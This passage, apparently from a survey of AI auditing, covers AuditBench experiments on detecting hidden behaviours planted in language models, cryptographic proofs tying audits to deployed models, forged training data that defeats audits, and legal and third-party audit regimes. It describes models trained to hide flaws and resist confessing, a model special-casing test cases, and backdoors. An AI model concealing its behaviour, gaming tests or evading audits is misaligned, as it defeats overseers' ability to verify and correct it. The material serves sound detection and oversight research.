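None of the five white-box tools that Sheshadri and colleagues tried did as well as the best black-box tools. The five were sparse autoencoders, activation oracles, two kinds of steering, and the logit lens, which lists the words that a middle layer's activity already points to. The white-box tools helped most on the document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, raising the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the corresponding conversation-trained models, the rate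 stayed around 34%. On models with KTO training, it was almost 4 percentage points lower with white-box tools than with chat alone.

This is evidence that more access does not always lead to a better audit, but it is weaker evidence that queries are enough. Prefilling and text completion count as black-box tools because they use only text input and output, though they require more control over the input format than an ordinary chat window gives. An auditor limited to the public product may therefore be unable to run the most successful methods in the benchmark.

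The 58.0% also depends heavily on how the researchers implanted the behaviours. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of document-trained models, which implies a success rate of about 31% on the conversation-trained ones. This may be because a model trained on documents about its own behaviour produces similar documents when it continues raw text. On the hardest group, conversation-trained models with KTO, success averaged 22.2% across all settings, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

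### Why good tools did not help the agent

Several tools produced relevant evidence when the researchers tested them separately, but the agent did no better with them. Sheshadri and colleagues identify three reasons.

The agent often failed to use a tool or used it badly. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never tried it. When it could write the start of the audited model's reply, it often chose words that model would probably have used anyway. Scaffolding helped because a second model did this work for the agent.

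Other tools distracted the agent. With the Petri transcripts, it questioned the model about a third as often as with chat alone, and in half of the Petri runs it used those questions to pursue Petri's suggestions, such as a desire for self-preservation. With Petri, the agent correctly identified a tendency to defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but it found a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. Steering towards honesty made models report faults they did not have, which the agent then investigated.

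The agent also failed to form the right hypothesis from correct evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The sparse autoencoder correctly highlighted features related to competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of checking how the model handled test cases.

A stronger agent might make fewer of these mistakes, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that scaffolding may matter less as agents improve. The white-box results therefore depend partly on the agent used, Claude Haiku 4.5. Even this agent could follow a clear lead from an internal tool. On one document-trained model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, it succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. But it succeeded in 15 with scaffolded text completion,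 which does not need the weights.

### Planted and natural flaws

A model organism is useful only if finding its flaw resembles finding a flaw in a model that people use. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) argue in *How to Train Your Model Organism* that researchers have paid too little attention to this. They propose that an organism should show the intended behaviour, keep the abilities of the model it came from, and have outputs and internal activity that look natural. According to them, AuditBench reported only the first of these three criteria, although Sheshadri and colleagues also checked whether training had damaged the models' ability to follow instructions.

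Testing an auditing tool on damaged models can make it look less useful than it is on healthier ones. Wang and colleagues examined 80 small model organisms from an earlier project, each trained to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by a hidden rule. Some could no longer give a reason for their decisions when asked. The researchers retrained all 80 with DPO, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, and this restored much of the lost ability. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. In a second set of 19, it also worked better on the models that had kept more general knowledge.

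They then trained medical models, each with one of three biases: towards diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, towards aggressive treatment for young patients, or towards low doses for Asian patients. An AI agent audited 163 of these models three times each. It found the racial bias most easily and the age bias least easily. Black-box success correlated at 0.79 with how often a model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning.

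An organism's quality had no simple relationship to how easy it was to audit. The Jacobian lens picked up more about the racial bias in models with better medical accuracy (a correlation of 0.49), but less about the gender bias in models with better chat quality (−0.40). Researchers therefore cannot correct an audit result by adding or subtracting a fixed amount for a damaged organism. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these are only correlations, so something else about the training may explain both the damage and the audit result.

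Their practical advice is to use DPO instead of training on example answers alone, to avoid mixing in general chat data without a specific reason, and to move the finished weights part of the way back towards the original model's:

W = (1 − q) · W_original + q · W_trained.

In one model with the age bias, the bias was as strong at q = 0.8 as at q = 1. At 0.6 and below it was too weak to count, even though the model's other qualities kept improving. Lowering q makes organisms more like the models they came from, but their flaws are still artificial.

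Natural flaws may be harder to find than planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model's internal activity, whereas a flaw that emerges throughout training may be more spread out. But natural flaws may also be easier to find if the model hasn't been trained to avoid confessing them. Success rates on planted flaws are therefore better for comparing tools than for estimating how many real flaws an audit would catch, and even the comparison can change with how the researchers trained the flawed models.

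AuditBench also contains no models without a planted behaviour, so it cannot be used to measure how often an agent would report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none. This makes it hard to interpret an audit that finds nothing. Suppose an auditor starts with a 10% estimate of the chance that a model has a hidden flaw. If the method finds 58% of such flaws and never raises a false alarm, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 4.5%. If it finds only 22%, as on the hardest models in AuditBench, the chance is still about 8%.

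## Cryptographic proofs that link an audit to the deployed model

An audit is of little use to a customer if the provider answers her with a different model. Providers of language models have a motive to do this because a smaller model costs less to run, as Qu, Sun and colleagues point out in *zkGPT*. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) adds that a routing service between the customer and the developer could swap the model without the developer's knowledge. Publishing the weights would let everyone check, but most providers want to keep them secret. Cryptography can link the audited model to the one in use without revealing the weights.

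### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

A commitment is a short string that ties a provider to one model. The provider computes

com = Commit(h; ρ),

where h stands for the model's weights and ρ is a random number, and publishes the result. The commitment is hiding if nobody can learn anything about the weights from it. It is binding if the provider cannot feasibly find a second model that fits the same string. Without the random number, an outsider could guess the toy network's few weights, compute the string for each guess and see which one matched.

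A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. For example, a lender could prove that the model it committed to gives a certain applicant a score below 1, without revealing the model's weights.

Many such proofs rest on a random check of an encoded computation. In a simplified version, the provider records every step of the computation and encodes the record as a polynomial, so that any mistake changes the polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points. If the degree is about a million (2²⁰) and the verifier picks a point at random from 2¹²⁴ numbers, a false record passes with a probability of at most 2⁻¹⁰⁴. The provider must commit to the record before it learns the point, or it could build a false record that passes there. Random masks keep the checked values from revealing the weights.

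### From the audit to each decision

A lender and an auditor can combine the two tools as follows:

1. The lender publishes a commitment to its model.
2. The auditor names a set of test applicants, and the lender proves in zero knowledge that the committed model meets the standard on them, such as 95% accuracy or an approval gap of at most 0.10.
3. If the proof is valid, the auditor signs the commitment.
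4. With each later decision, the lender sends a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model produced it from the applicant's data. She checks the proof against the signed commitment.

Step 4 stops the lender from changing its model after the audit, which an auditor limited to queries cannot prevent if the model is flexible enough. It also stops the lender from treating real customers differently from the test applicants, which private information retrieval cannot prevent. But the proof covers only the computation, so if the lender adds data that the applicant cannot see, such as a credit agency's rating, a valid proof does not show that the data is correct.

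### What providers can prove

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) examines nine published schemes for auditing a model that stays secret. The last column concerns an attack described below.

| Scheme | Property | Can forged training data defeat it? |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and others' scheme for decision trees | Accuracy | Yes, if the audit data are public |
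| zkCNN (image networks) | Accuracy | Yes, if the audit data are public |
| ezDPS (a pipeline of classical methods) | Accuracy | Yes, if the audit data are public |
| Kang and others' scheme for neural networks | Accuracy | No |
| Confidential-PROFITT (decision trees) | Group fairness | Yes |
| P2NIA | Group fairness, on data the provider supplies | Yes |
| OATH | Group fairness, including on customers' own queries | No |
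| FairProof (neural networks) | Individual fairness | No |
| Confidential-DPproof | Private training | Yes |

P2NIA uses no cryptographic proof, so the provider can lie about the model's answers. FairProof gives each customer a certificate that similar people would get the same decision. The certificate closely resembles a certified radius and comes with a zero-knowledge proof that the provider calculated it correctly. "Private training" means training with differential privacy, which adds enough noise that no single person's record has much effect on the model.

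The same tools could verify some explanations. To prove a counterfactual, a lender would need two proofs of the kind in step 4, one for the applicant's real data and one for the changed data. The applicant would then know that the lender had not invented the explanation, as it could in fairwashing. The lender could still choose the most convenient of many true counterfactuals, unless it also proved that no other counterfactual is closer to the applicant's real data.

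### The cost of proving a language model's answers

Proving a computation takes far longer than running it, but the size of the largest models for which researchers can produce proofs has grown quickly. The figures below come from different hardware and from proofs of somewhat different statements, so they show only the rough scale.

| System | Model | Parameters | Work proved | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
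| DeepProve | GPT-2 Large | 0.8 billion | 16 tokens | 526 s |
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 7 billion | One full run | 388 s |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | 24 windows of 1,024 tokens | about 220 s |

The DeepProve figure comes from *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), which ran it on 32 processor threads, and the zkLLM figure comes from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). The other two systems each used one graphics processor. Committing to the weights is a separate step that takes a little over two minutes per billion parameters in *zkLLMPoT* (2026), but the provider has to do it only once per model.

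*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports that a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens and costs 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. An audit with 10,000 such requests would cost about $640 and occupy one graphics processor for eleven days. That is affordable for an audit, but a provider is unlikely to accept it for every customer's message. Sable's proofs are also not zero-knowledge. Each one leaks a little about the weights, and about 20,000 are enough to reveal a closed model, so Solberg recommends them for models whose weights are already public.

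FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026, hides the weights. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts its overhead at 70 to 95 times ordinary use. Solberg, whose system competes with FlashProve, says that a FlashProve proof by default checks only one token, the model's most likely continuation of the text so far. It does not check random sampling, and a reply that the provider has cut short passes as a shorter reply.

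Both systems prove statements about an integer version of the model. Rounding makes an ordinary language model's results depend on the software and on how many requests the server processes together, so there is no single correct output to prove. The integer version is a slightly different model, and for Qwen2.5-32B its most likely next token matched the original's at only 86.3% of positions. An auditor who tested the original would have to test the integer version too, because the proofs cover only that version.

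*Towards Verifiable AI* describes a much faster alternative. The provider commits to all the internal values of a run, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, and then reveals the values along one path through the network. The verifier checks these in 12 milliseconds. But the check directly covers only the revealed path and discloses the weights on it, so it provides weaker evidence and less secrecy than a zero-knowledge proof of the whole run.

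### Forged training data

A valid proof can still support a false conclusion. Suppose auditors always test lenders on the same public set of 1,000 past applicants. A lender that wants to refuse nearly everyone could train a model on those 1,000 cases with their true outcomes, plus many invented cases that teach it to refuse anyone else. The model would then score almost perfectly on the audit but refuse nearly all real applicants.

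The lender has correctly proved that the committed model is accurate on these 1,000 cases, without breaking any of the cryptography. But the auditor wants to conclude that the model will be accurate on new applicants, and that inference is sound only if the model does not depend on the sample. Designers of zero-knowledge proofs protect the random check inside the proof by making the prover commit before it learns which point will be checked. An audit on known data breaks the same rule, because the lender knows the test cases before it commits to a model.

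Luck and colleagues tested the attack mainly on decision trees and public datasets. In one case, the provider could prove an accuracy of over 99% on the audit data for a model that was right on less than 30% of new cases from the same population. In another test, the gap between men and women was close to 0 on the audit data and close to 1 on other data. The attack also worked when the provider knew only a small part of the audit data. It was weaker on neural networks, whose accuracy on US employment data averaged 89% on the audit cases and 70% on new ones, but that difference is still large enough to mislead an auditor.

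A proof that the provider followed the prescribed training procedure would not expose the forged data, because the provider did follow the procedure. Comparing the training data statistically with the audit data also fails, because the provider can make the averages match by adding more copies of the audit cases to the training data. Data forged this way passed standard tests for equal means and variances more easily than honest data did.

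Six of the nine schemes in the table are at least partly vulnerable. The three marked "if the audit data are public" are vulnerable when used with public test sets, which their designers suggested but did not require. Confidential-DPproof fails for a different reason. Private training sets the amount of noise on the assumption that each person's record appears once. If the provider enters a record 50 times, that person can have up to 50 times as much influence on the model, and the noise no longer hides that influence. The provider can do this without knowing any audit data.

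### Drawing the audit data after the commitment

The remedy for accuracy and group fairness is to draw the audit data at random only after the provider has committed to its model. The model then cannot depend on the sample, however the provider trained it. Suppose the auditor wants an error rate of at most t and accepts a measured rate of up to t + δ on n cases. Luck and colleagues use a standard inequality to show that a model with a true error rate above t + 2δ passes with a probability of at most

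2e^(−2nδ²).

The same formula limits the chance that a model with an error rate of t or less fails. With 10,000 cases and δ = 0.02, both chances are below 0.1%. An auditor who wants at most 5% errors would accept up to 7% in the sample and could be confident that the true rate was no more than 9%.

The margins double for the demographic parity gap. With 10,000 people in each group and δ = 0.02, a limit of 0.10 means accepting a measured gap of up to 0.14 and concluding that the true gap is at most 0.18. This bound is very cautious, because the sampling error in such a large audit rarely exceeds 0.02.

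The provider usually sees the audit data during the proof, so the auditor needs fresh data for every audit. Auditors could avoid this by keeping the data encrypted during the audit or by continuously checking customers' real queries, as OATH does, though both complicate the process. The auditor should also limit repeat attempts. If a bad model has a 0.1% chance of passing each attempt, a provider that tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance of passing at least once.

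Fresh data also usually miss rare failures. If a backdoor's trigger appears in one application in a million, a sample of 10,000 will miss it 99% of the time. Fresh data do not help with private training either, because the provider has to choose the training data. Luck and colleagues suggest that each person could sign their own record so that the provider could not enter it twice, but they leave an efficient version to future work.

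### Certifying directional sharpness

Fresh cases with known outcomes can be hard to obtain, especially in lending. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that needs no test data. The measure builds on sharpness, which is how much a model's loss (its error score on the training data) rises when its weights change slightly. Models with low sharpness tend to perform better on new data.

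Conventional measures examine the finished model once, usually on all the training data together. Directional sharpness tracks how the model responds to a series of small changes:

1. Draw a small random batch of training examples, such as 8 or 16.
2. Calculate the loss L on the batch and the sharpness s, which in the simplest version is a fixed radius times the length of the loss gradient.
3. Change the weights by one step of sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for regions of low sharpness.
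4. Repeat this 5 or 10 times, and take the standard deviation of log(s²/L) over the steps.

A low value means the model stays stable. Small batches help because gradients from different examples can cancel out when averaged over the full data. If one example's gradient is 3 and another's is −3, the full-data gradient is 0 and the model looks flat, but either example alone shows a steep slope.

Tan and colleagues trained 1,152 image classifiers and compared several measures with the gap between each model's test loss and training loss. The rank correlation was 0.90 for directional sharpness at its best setting and at most 0.64 for the conventional measures. They also compared a clean model with a backdoored model of the same ordinary accuracy. The clean model's directional sharpness was 6% of the backdoored model's, while its conventional sharpness was 59% of the backdoored model's.

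Because the measure needs only a few steps, a provider can prove its value much faster than it can prove a whole training run. For a small image network, Tan and colleagues estimate that the proof would take 89 minutes instead of 118,671 hours (more than 13 years). They extrapolated both times from another system's published figures. In their setting, the verifier has the model and only the training data stay secret, so the method suits a lender willing to show its weights to a regulator.

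The certificate proves the value of the measure, but the link between that value and good performance on new data is empirical. The supporting theorem shows that sharpness stays bounded around a stable model and that exponential growth rules out stability. It does not show that a model with a low score is stable. The verifier also has to choose a pass mark by testing models of known quality on similar tasks.

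Tan and colleagues assume that the training data are authentic and explicitly exclude providers that forge them, so their method does not defend against the attack described by Luck and colleagues. It also cannot detect the backdoors described by Goldwasser and colleagues, which no efficient program can find. It seems most useful for catching accidental faults, such as wrong labels, and for adding to the evidence from a test on fresh data.

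### Trusted hardware

A special chip can link an audit to the deployed model without a proof of every calculation. When the server starts, the chip computes a digest of the software and weights the server has loaded, and signs the digest with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip. A customer checks the signature and compares the digest with the one the auditor approved. The model runs as ordinary code, so the provider avoids the long proving times and the switch to integer arithmetic.

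The customer must trust the manufacturer and assume that nobody has extracted the key or tampered with the chip. That is a strong assumption, because the provider she wants protection from often has the machine in its own building. Solberg argues that only a cryptographic proof gives a guarantee that rests on cryptographic assumptions alone.

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes a related use, in which servers must prove they are trustworthy before they can read encrypted data. This protects users' messages and the model's weights from theft. It would show customers which model answered them only if the signed digest covered the weights and an auditor had published the approved model's digest.

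### Statistical tests for a swapped model

An outsider with neither proofs nor special hardware can only look for changes in a service's answers. Randomness and rounding make even an honest service's answers vary, so the tester has to compare how often each answer appears rather than look for exact matches, and accept some errors.

Suppose the audited model answers a question with "yes" 70% of the time and a cheaper model does so 60% of the time. The tester asks the question repeatedly and reports a swap if the share of "yes" answers falls below about 65%. The number of queries needed depends on the error rates the tester will accept and on how often the provider uses the cheaper model.

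| Share of requests that go to the cheaper model | False alarms and missed swaps, each | Queries needed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5% | about 240 |
| All | 0.1% | about 860 |
| One in ten | 5% | about 23,000 |

In the last row, the overall share of "yes" answers falls only to 69%, so the tester needs a higher threshold and almost a hundred times as many queries. A false-alarm rate of 5% is also too high for routine monitoring, because a regulator that tested 1,000 honest services would accuse about 50 of them.

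These figures assume that the tester knows the audited model's true frequencies, has found a question that separates the two models, and sends queries that look like ordinary users' queries. A provider that recognises the test can route those queries to the audited model. Tests of answer quality are weaker still. In Solberg's experiments with two newer Qwen models, the integer versions scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on a standard knowledge test, so a tester would need thousands of questions to detect the change.

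An auditor who has the model's weights can use stronger evidence than the text of its answers. With a method called TOPLOC, the provider sends a short digest of the model's internal activity along with its answer. The auditor runs the same text through its own copy of the model and checks whether the activity matches within a tolerance. A looser tolerance lets more altered models pass, while a stricter one flags more servers that run the correct model but round numbers differently. Customers cannot run this check if the weights are secret, so they would have to rely on an auditor to keep checking samples of the service's answers.

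## Certification and audit under laws, standards and company agreements

Most people who depend on an opaque system cannot examine it themselves and must trust an institution that has examined it. The institution may base its approval on documents, the provider's management processes, test results or the model itself. *Black box algorithms and the rights of individuals* argues that approval schemes, event logs and statistical tests serve people better than explanations do. Its example is a song recommender for the streaming service KKBOX, which averaged the predictions of five algorithms. Experts had derived about nine-tenths of its 185 input features from the original data, so an explanation would have had to refer to quantities no listener had seen. An expert body could still test whether the recommendations were accurate. The argument is reasonable, but many institutions grant approval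 without running the model.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, sets extra requirements for "high-risk" systems. These include systems that rate people's creditworthiness, screen job applicants or perform safety functions in products such as medical devices. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements on risk management, data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

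For lending, hiring and most other listed uses, the provider assesses itself. It checks its quality-management system, compares its technical documentation with the requirements, and confirms that it designed the system as the documentation describes. It then signs a declaration of conformity. This procedure is not an audit, because an audit requires someone other than the system's builders.

Outside assessors, called notified bodies, examine some biometric systems and many products that already needed outside approval. Under the Act's procedure for biometric systems, the notified body reviews the provider's management and documentation and can obtain the training and test data. If the provider's tests do not satisfy the notified body, it must run its own. It can demand the trained model and its parameters only after it has exhausted all other reasonable ways of checking conformity. Casper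 and colleagues, by contrast, consider such white-box access necessary for a rigorous audit.

The Act requires systems to have an "appropriate" level of robustness and to be tested against thresholds that the provider has set in advance. It does not set a certified radius or error rate or require formal proofs, though a provider could include a robustness certificate in its documentation. Organisations that use a high-risk system must be able to interpret its output, and people affected by certain decisions can ask for an explanation of the system's role. The Act does not specify how to test whether such an explanation is faithful.

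Harmonised standards are meant to turn words like "appropriate" into specific criteria. A provider that follows them is legally presumed to comply. In 2023 the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write them by April 2025, but the first draft, on quality management, reached public consultation only in October 2025. The delay was one of the main reasons for postponing the high-risk duties. Under an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, those duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. A lender therefore does not have to assess its credit model under the Act until December 2027.

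The Commission has stronger powers over general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate them itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and to demand access through an interface or to the source code. It can restrict a model's sale and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Only this part of the Act lets a public authority examine a leading language model without the provider choosing the examiner.

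### ISO/IEC 42001 and aviation

ISO/IEC 42001 is a voluntary international standard for how an organisation manages AI. Auditors from an accredited body read policies, risk assessments and records, interview staff, and check that the organisation follows its own procedures. Certification normally lasts three years, with a shorter check each year. The auditors might confirm that a lender has a process for measuring bias and uses it, but they would not decide whether a 25-point gap in approval rates, like the toy lender's, is acceptable. Certification is therefore useful evidence of the company's diligence but provides little information about any particular model. ISO/IEC 42001 is also not a harmonised standard, so following it creates no presumption of compliance with the AI Act.

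Aviation regulators ask for much more evidence about the component itself. In conventional avionics, engineers trace every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. In *Vers la certification des systèmes avioniques basés sur l'apprentissage automatique*, a thesis written jointly with Airbus, Vidot (2022) explains that learned components do not fit this method because part of the requirement is in the training data and nobody has written it down. Vidot concluded that such components could not yet be formally approved.

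Testing alone cannot fill the gap. To show with 95% confidence that a catastrophic failure happens less than once in a billion hours, engineers would need about three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight. Aviation regulators therefore also rely on evidence about how engineers built a component and how the rest of the aircraft contains its failures. Guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adapts this approach to machine learning. The applicant defines the conditions in which the component will operate, shows that the training data cover them, and demonstrates that the model performs stably on new data. The applicant also provides explanations suited to the engineers who investigate faults and the crew who use the output. The guidance assumes that the model stops learning before approval.

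Aviation is also the most open of these regimes to formal proofs, which can already replace some tests of conventional software. Vidot illustrates how they could support the approval of a learned component. He used a solver to analyse a neural network that estimates an aircraft's braking distance. If a brake gets worse, the estimate should not get shorter. The solver calculated lower and upper bounds on the share of the input space in which the network breaks this rule. Such a property relates more directly to safety than a certified radius does, but satisfying it does not show that the estimated distance is correct.

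| Route | Who examines | Formal proofs | Explanations | Independent tests of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, lending and hiring | The provider | Accepted as evidence | Required in general terms | Not required |
| AI Act, notified body | An outside assessor | Accepted as evidence | Required in general terms | Required if the provider's tests fall short |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An accredited auditor | Not required | Not required | Not required |
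| EASA guidance | The aviation authority | Accepted for some objectives | Required for engineers and crew where relevant | For critical software, someone other than the developer verifies the work |

### New York City's hiring law

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law that requires employers to commission a yearly bias audit of certain automated hiring tools and publish a summary. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If the toy network selected job applicants instead of borrowers, its rates of 75% and 50% would give an impact ratio of 0.67. US regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.67 and still comply.

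*Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright, Muenster and colleagues, reports that student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that the law requires employers to give applicants. The law covers only tools that largely determine a decision, and employers judge for themselves whether their tools do. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether an employer that posts nothing is breaking the law, uses no such tool, or has decided that its recruiters have enough influence that the law does not cover its tool.

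The city's enforcement did little to resolve this. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the responsible department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The department relied largely on complaints and had received only two in two years. When the auditors made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, three-quarters did not reach the right place. Few applicants would complain in any case, because they seldom know that a tool has rejected them.

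The count is probably low partly because the law is too narrow and partly because employers ignore it. Stricter enforcement would help only with the second problem. The city would also need to require employers to declare which tools they use, including those they consider exempt, so that it could tell whether a missing audit was a violation.

### Platform audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The audit covers their duties under the Act, including how they assess and reduce risks from their recommendation algorithms. The European Commission decides which companies meet the threshold, so a company can't avoid the audit by reinterpreting the definition. The first platforms published their audit reports in late 2024, and large accounting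 firms did most of the audits.

An auditor gives a positive, positive-with-comments or negative opinion on each duty, and one negative opinion makes the overall opinion negative. A company that receives anything less than a fully positive opinion has a month to explain how it will respond. This makes failures visible, but an overall "negative" can mean one minor breach or many serious ones, so counting negative opinions is a poor way to compare platforms.

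The weakness of these audits is that the Act requires "reasonable" and "effective" measures against systemic risks, but there is no agreed standard for judging either. Under the Commission's audit rules, the platform gives the auditor the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance. An auditor who adopts them may be testing only whether the platform meets its own interpretation of the law. Still, auditors needed a starting point, and publishing the benchmarks lets critics challenge them. The audits also do not replace enforcement by the Commission, which fined the social network X €120 million in December 2025 after its own investigation.

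### Four levels of assurance for frontier AI

In most countries, no comparable law requires regular audits of the companies that build the most advanced AI models, so auditors' access depends largely on agreements. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence such an audit deserves.

| Level | Access | What could still escape the auditor | Expected readiness |
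|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on and off; some internal information | Differences between documents and practice | Already achievable |
| 2 | Grey-box access, samples of training logs, records of computing power, incident reports, interviews across the company | Problems in areas not sampled; hidden training runs | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3 | White-box access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine any decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027 |
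| 4 | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, inspections at short notice, several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues assumed that large investments would begin soon when they set the dates for the two highest levels. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They estimate, very roughly, that a level 2 audit costs $1 million or more and that the higher levels cost several million dollars a year.

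The main difference between levels 1 and 2 is how far the auditor relies on the company's word. At level 1, the auditor might report finding no sign in three weeks of queries that a model can reliably assist with new cyberattacks. At level 2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests, checks that staff followed the release procedure, and uses statistical signatures to confirm that the tested model is the deployed one.

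### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The evaluator METR had unusually deep access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research and development. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team spent about eleven weeks at the company, from 12 August to 29 October, doing work equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time jobs. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models itself. The assessment therefore had much of the organisational access of level 2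 but lacked its technical tests, and it addressed one question, not the company's safety as a whole.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. Its main analysis of benchmark scores gave 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. As Brinsa notes, this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models. Other reasonable assumptions gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up. Both estimates are informed judgements, and the confidence interval makes the estimate of the speed-up look more precise than it is.

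Access to internal documents still produced a finding that no number of queries could have. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered a higher true figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

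Readers cannot check most of this, because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is much better than silent redaction, because readers know where they are relying on METR's judgement.

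The UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee then asked Anthropic for the full report. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day in a letter with the same title, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. His request is hard to refuse on the grounds Anthropic gave, because a confidential reader would not pass the details to competitors, although each extra copy adds some risk of a leak. Brundage and colleagues likewise recommend that auditors publish a summary and give the unredacted report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. The committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November, had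 already listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among the gaps in UK regulation.

### Who pays, and who controls access

An auditor whose client can replace it has a reason to be lenient. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where each factory normally chose and paid its own pollution auditor. In the experimental group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less. An auditor chosen and paid by an AI company has the same incentive to be lenient, although an AI company is much harder to check than a smokestack.

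METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but it still depends on the company for access. Bot Mutiny reports that METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities, and METR reached no conclusion on that point. Brundage and colleagues argue that when a company refuses access without good reason, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. That would give companies a reason to grant access, but an auditor can apply the rule only if it can manage without the client.

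The terms have also changed from one engagement to the next:

- In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a pilot. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states wherever a redaction mattered to its conclusions.
- For a September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) received scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview and ten business days of access to the model. Anthropic could review and edit the text.
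- In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal risk report. Anthropic could veto publication, but it made no redactions.

In mid-October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" and said that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Jurkovic and colleagues took on their review before this announcement and did not have such access. The new terms are progress, but Anthropic grants the access voluntarily and can withdraw it.

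The proposed remedies include public disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. Brundage and colleagues would also require someone other than the audited company to pay for audits at level 3 and above, and they want a body that audits the auditors. The Digital Services Act already forbids fees that depend on the result and limits an auditor to ten consecutive years with one platform, but the platform still pays for the audit.

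Independence rules can worsen a shortage of qualified auditors. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. A strict waiting period would have prevented the conflict, but it might also discourage experts from becoming auditors.

### When findings expire

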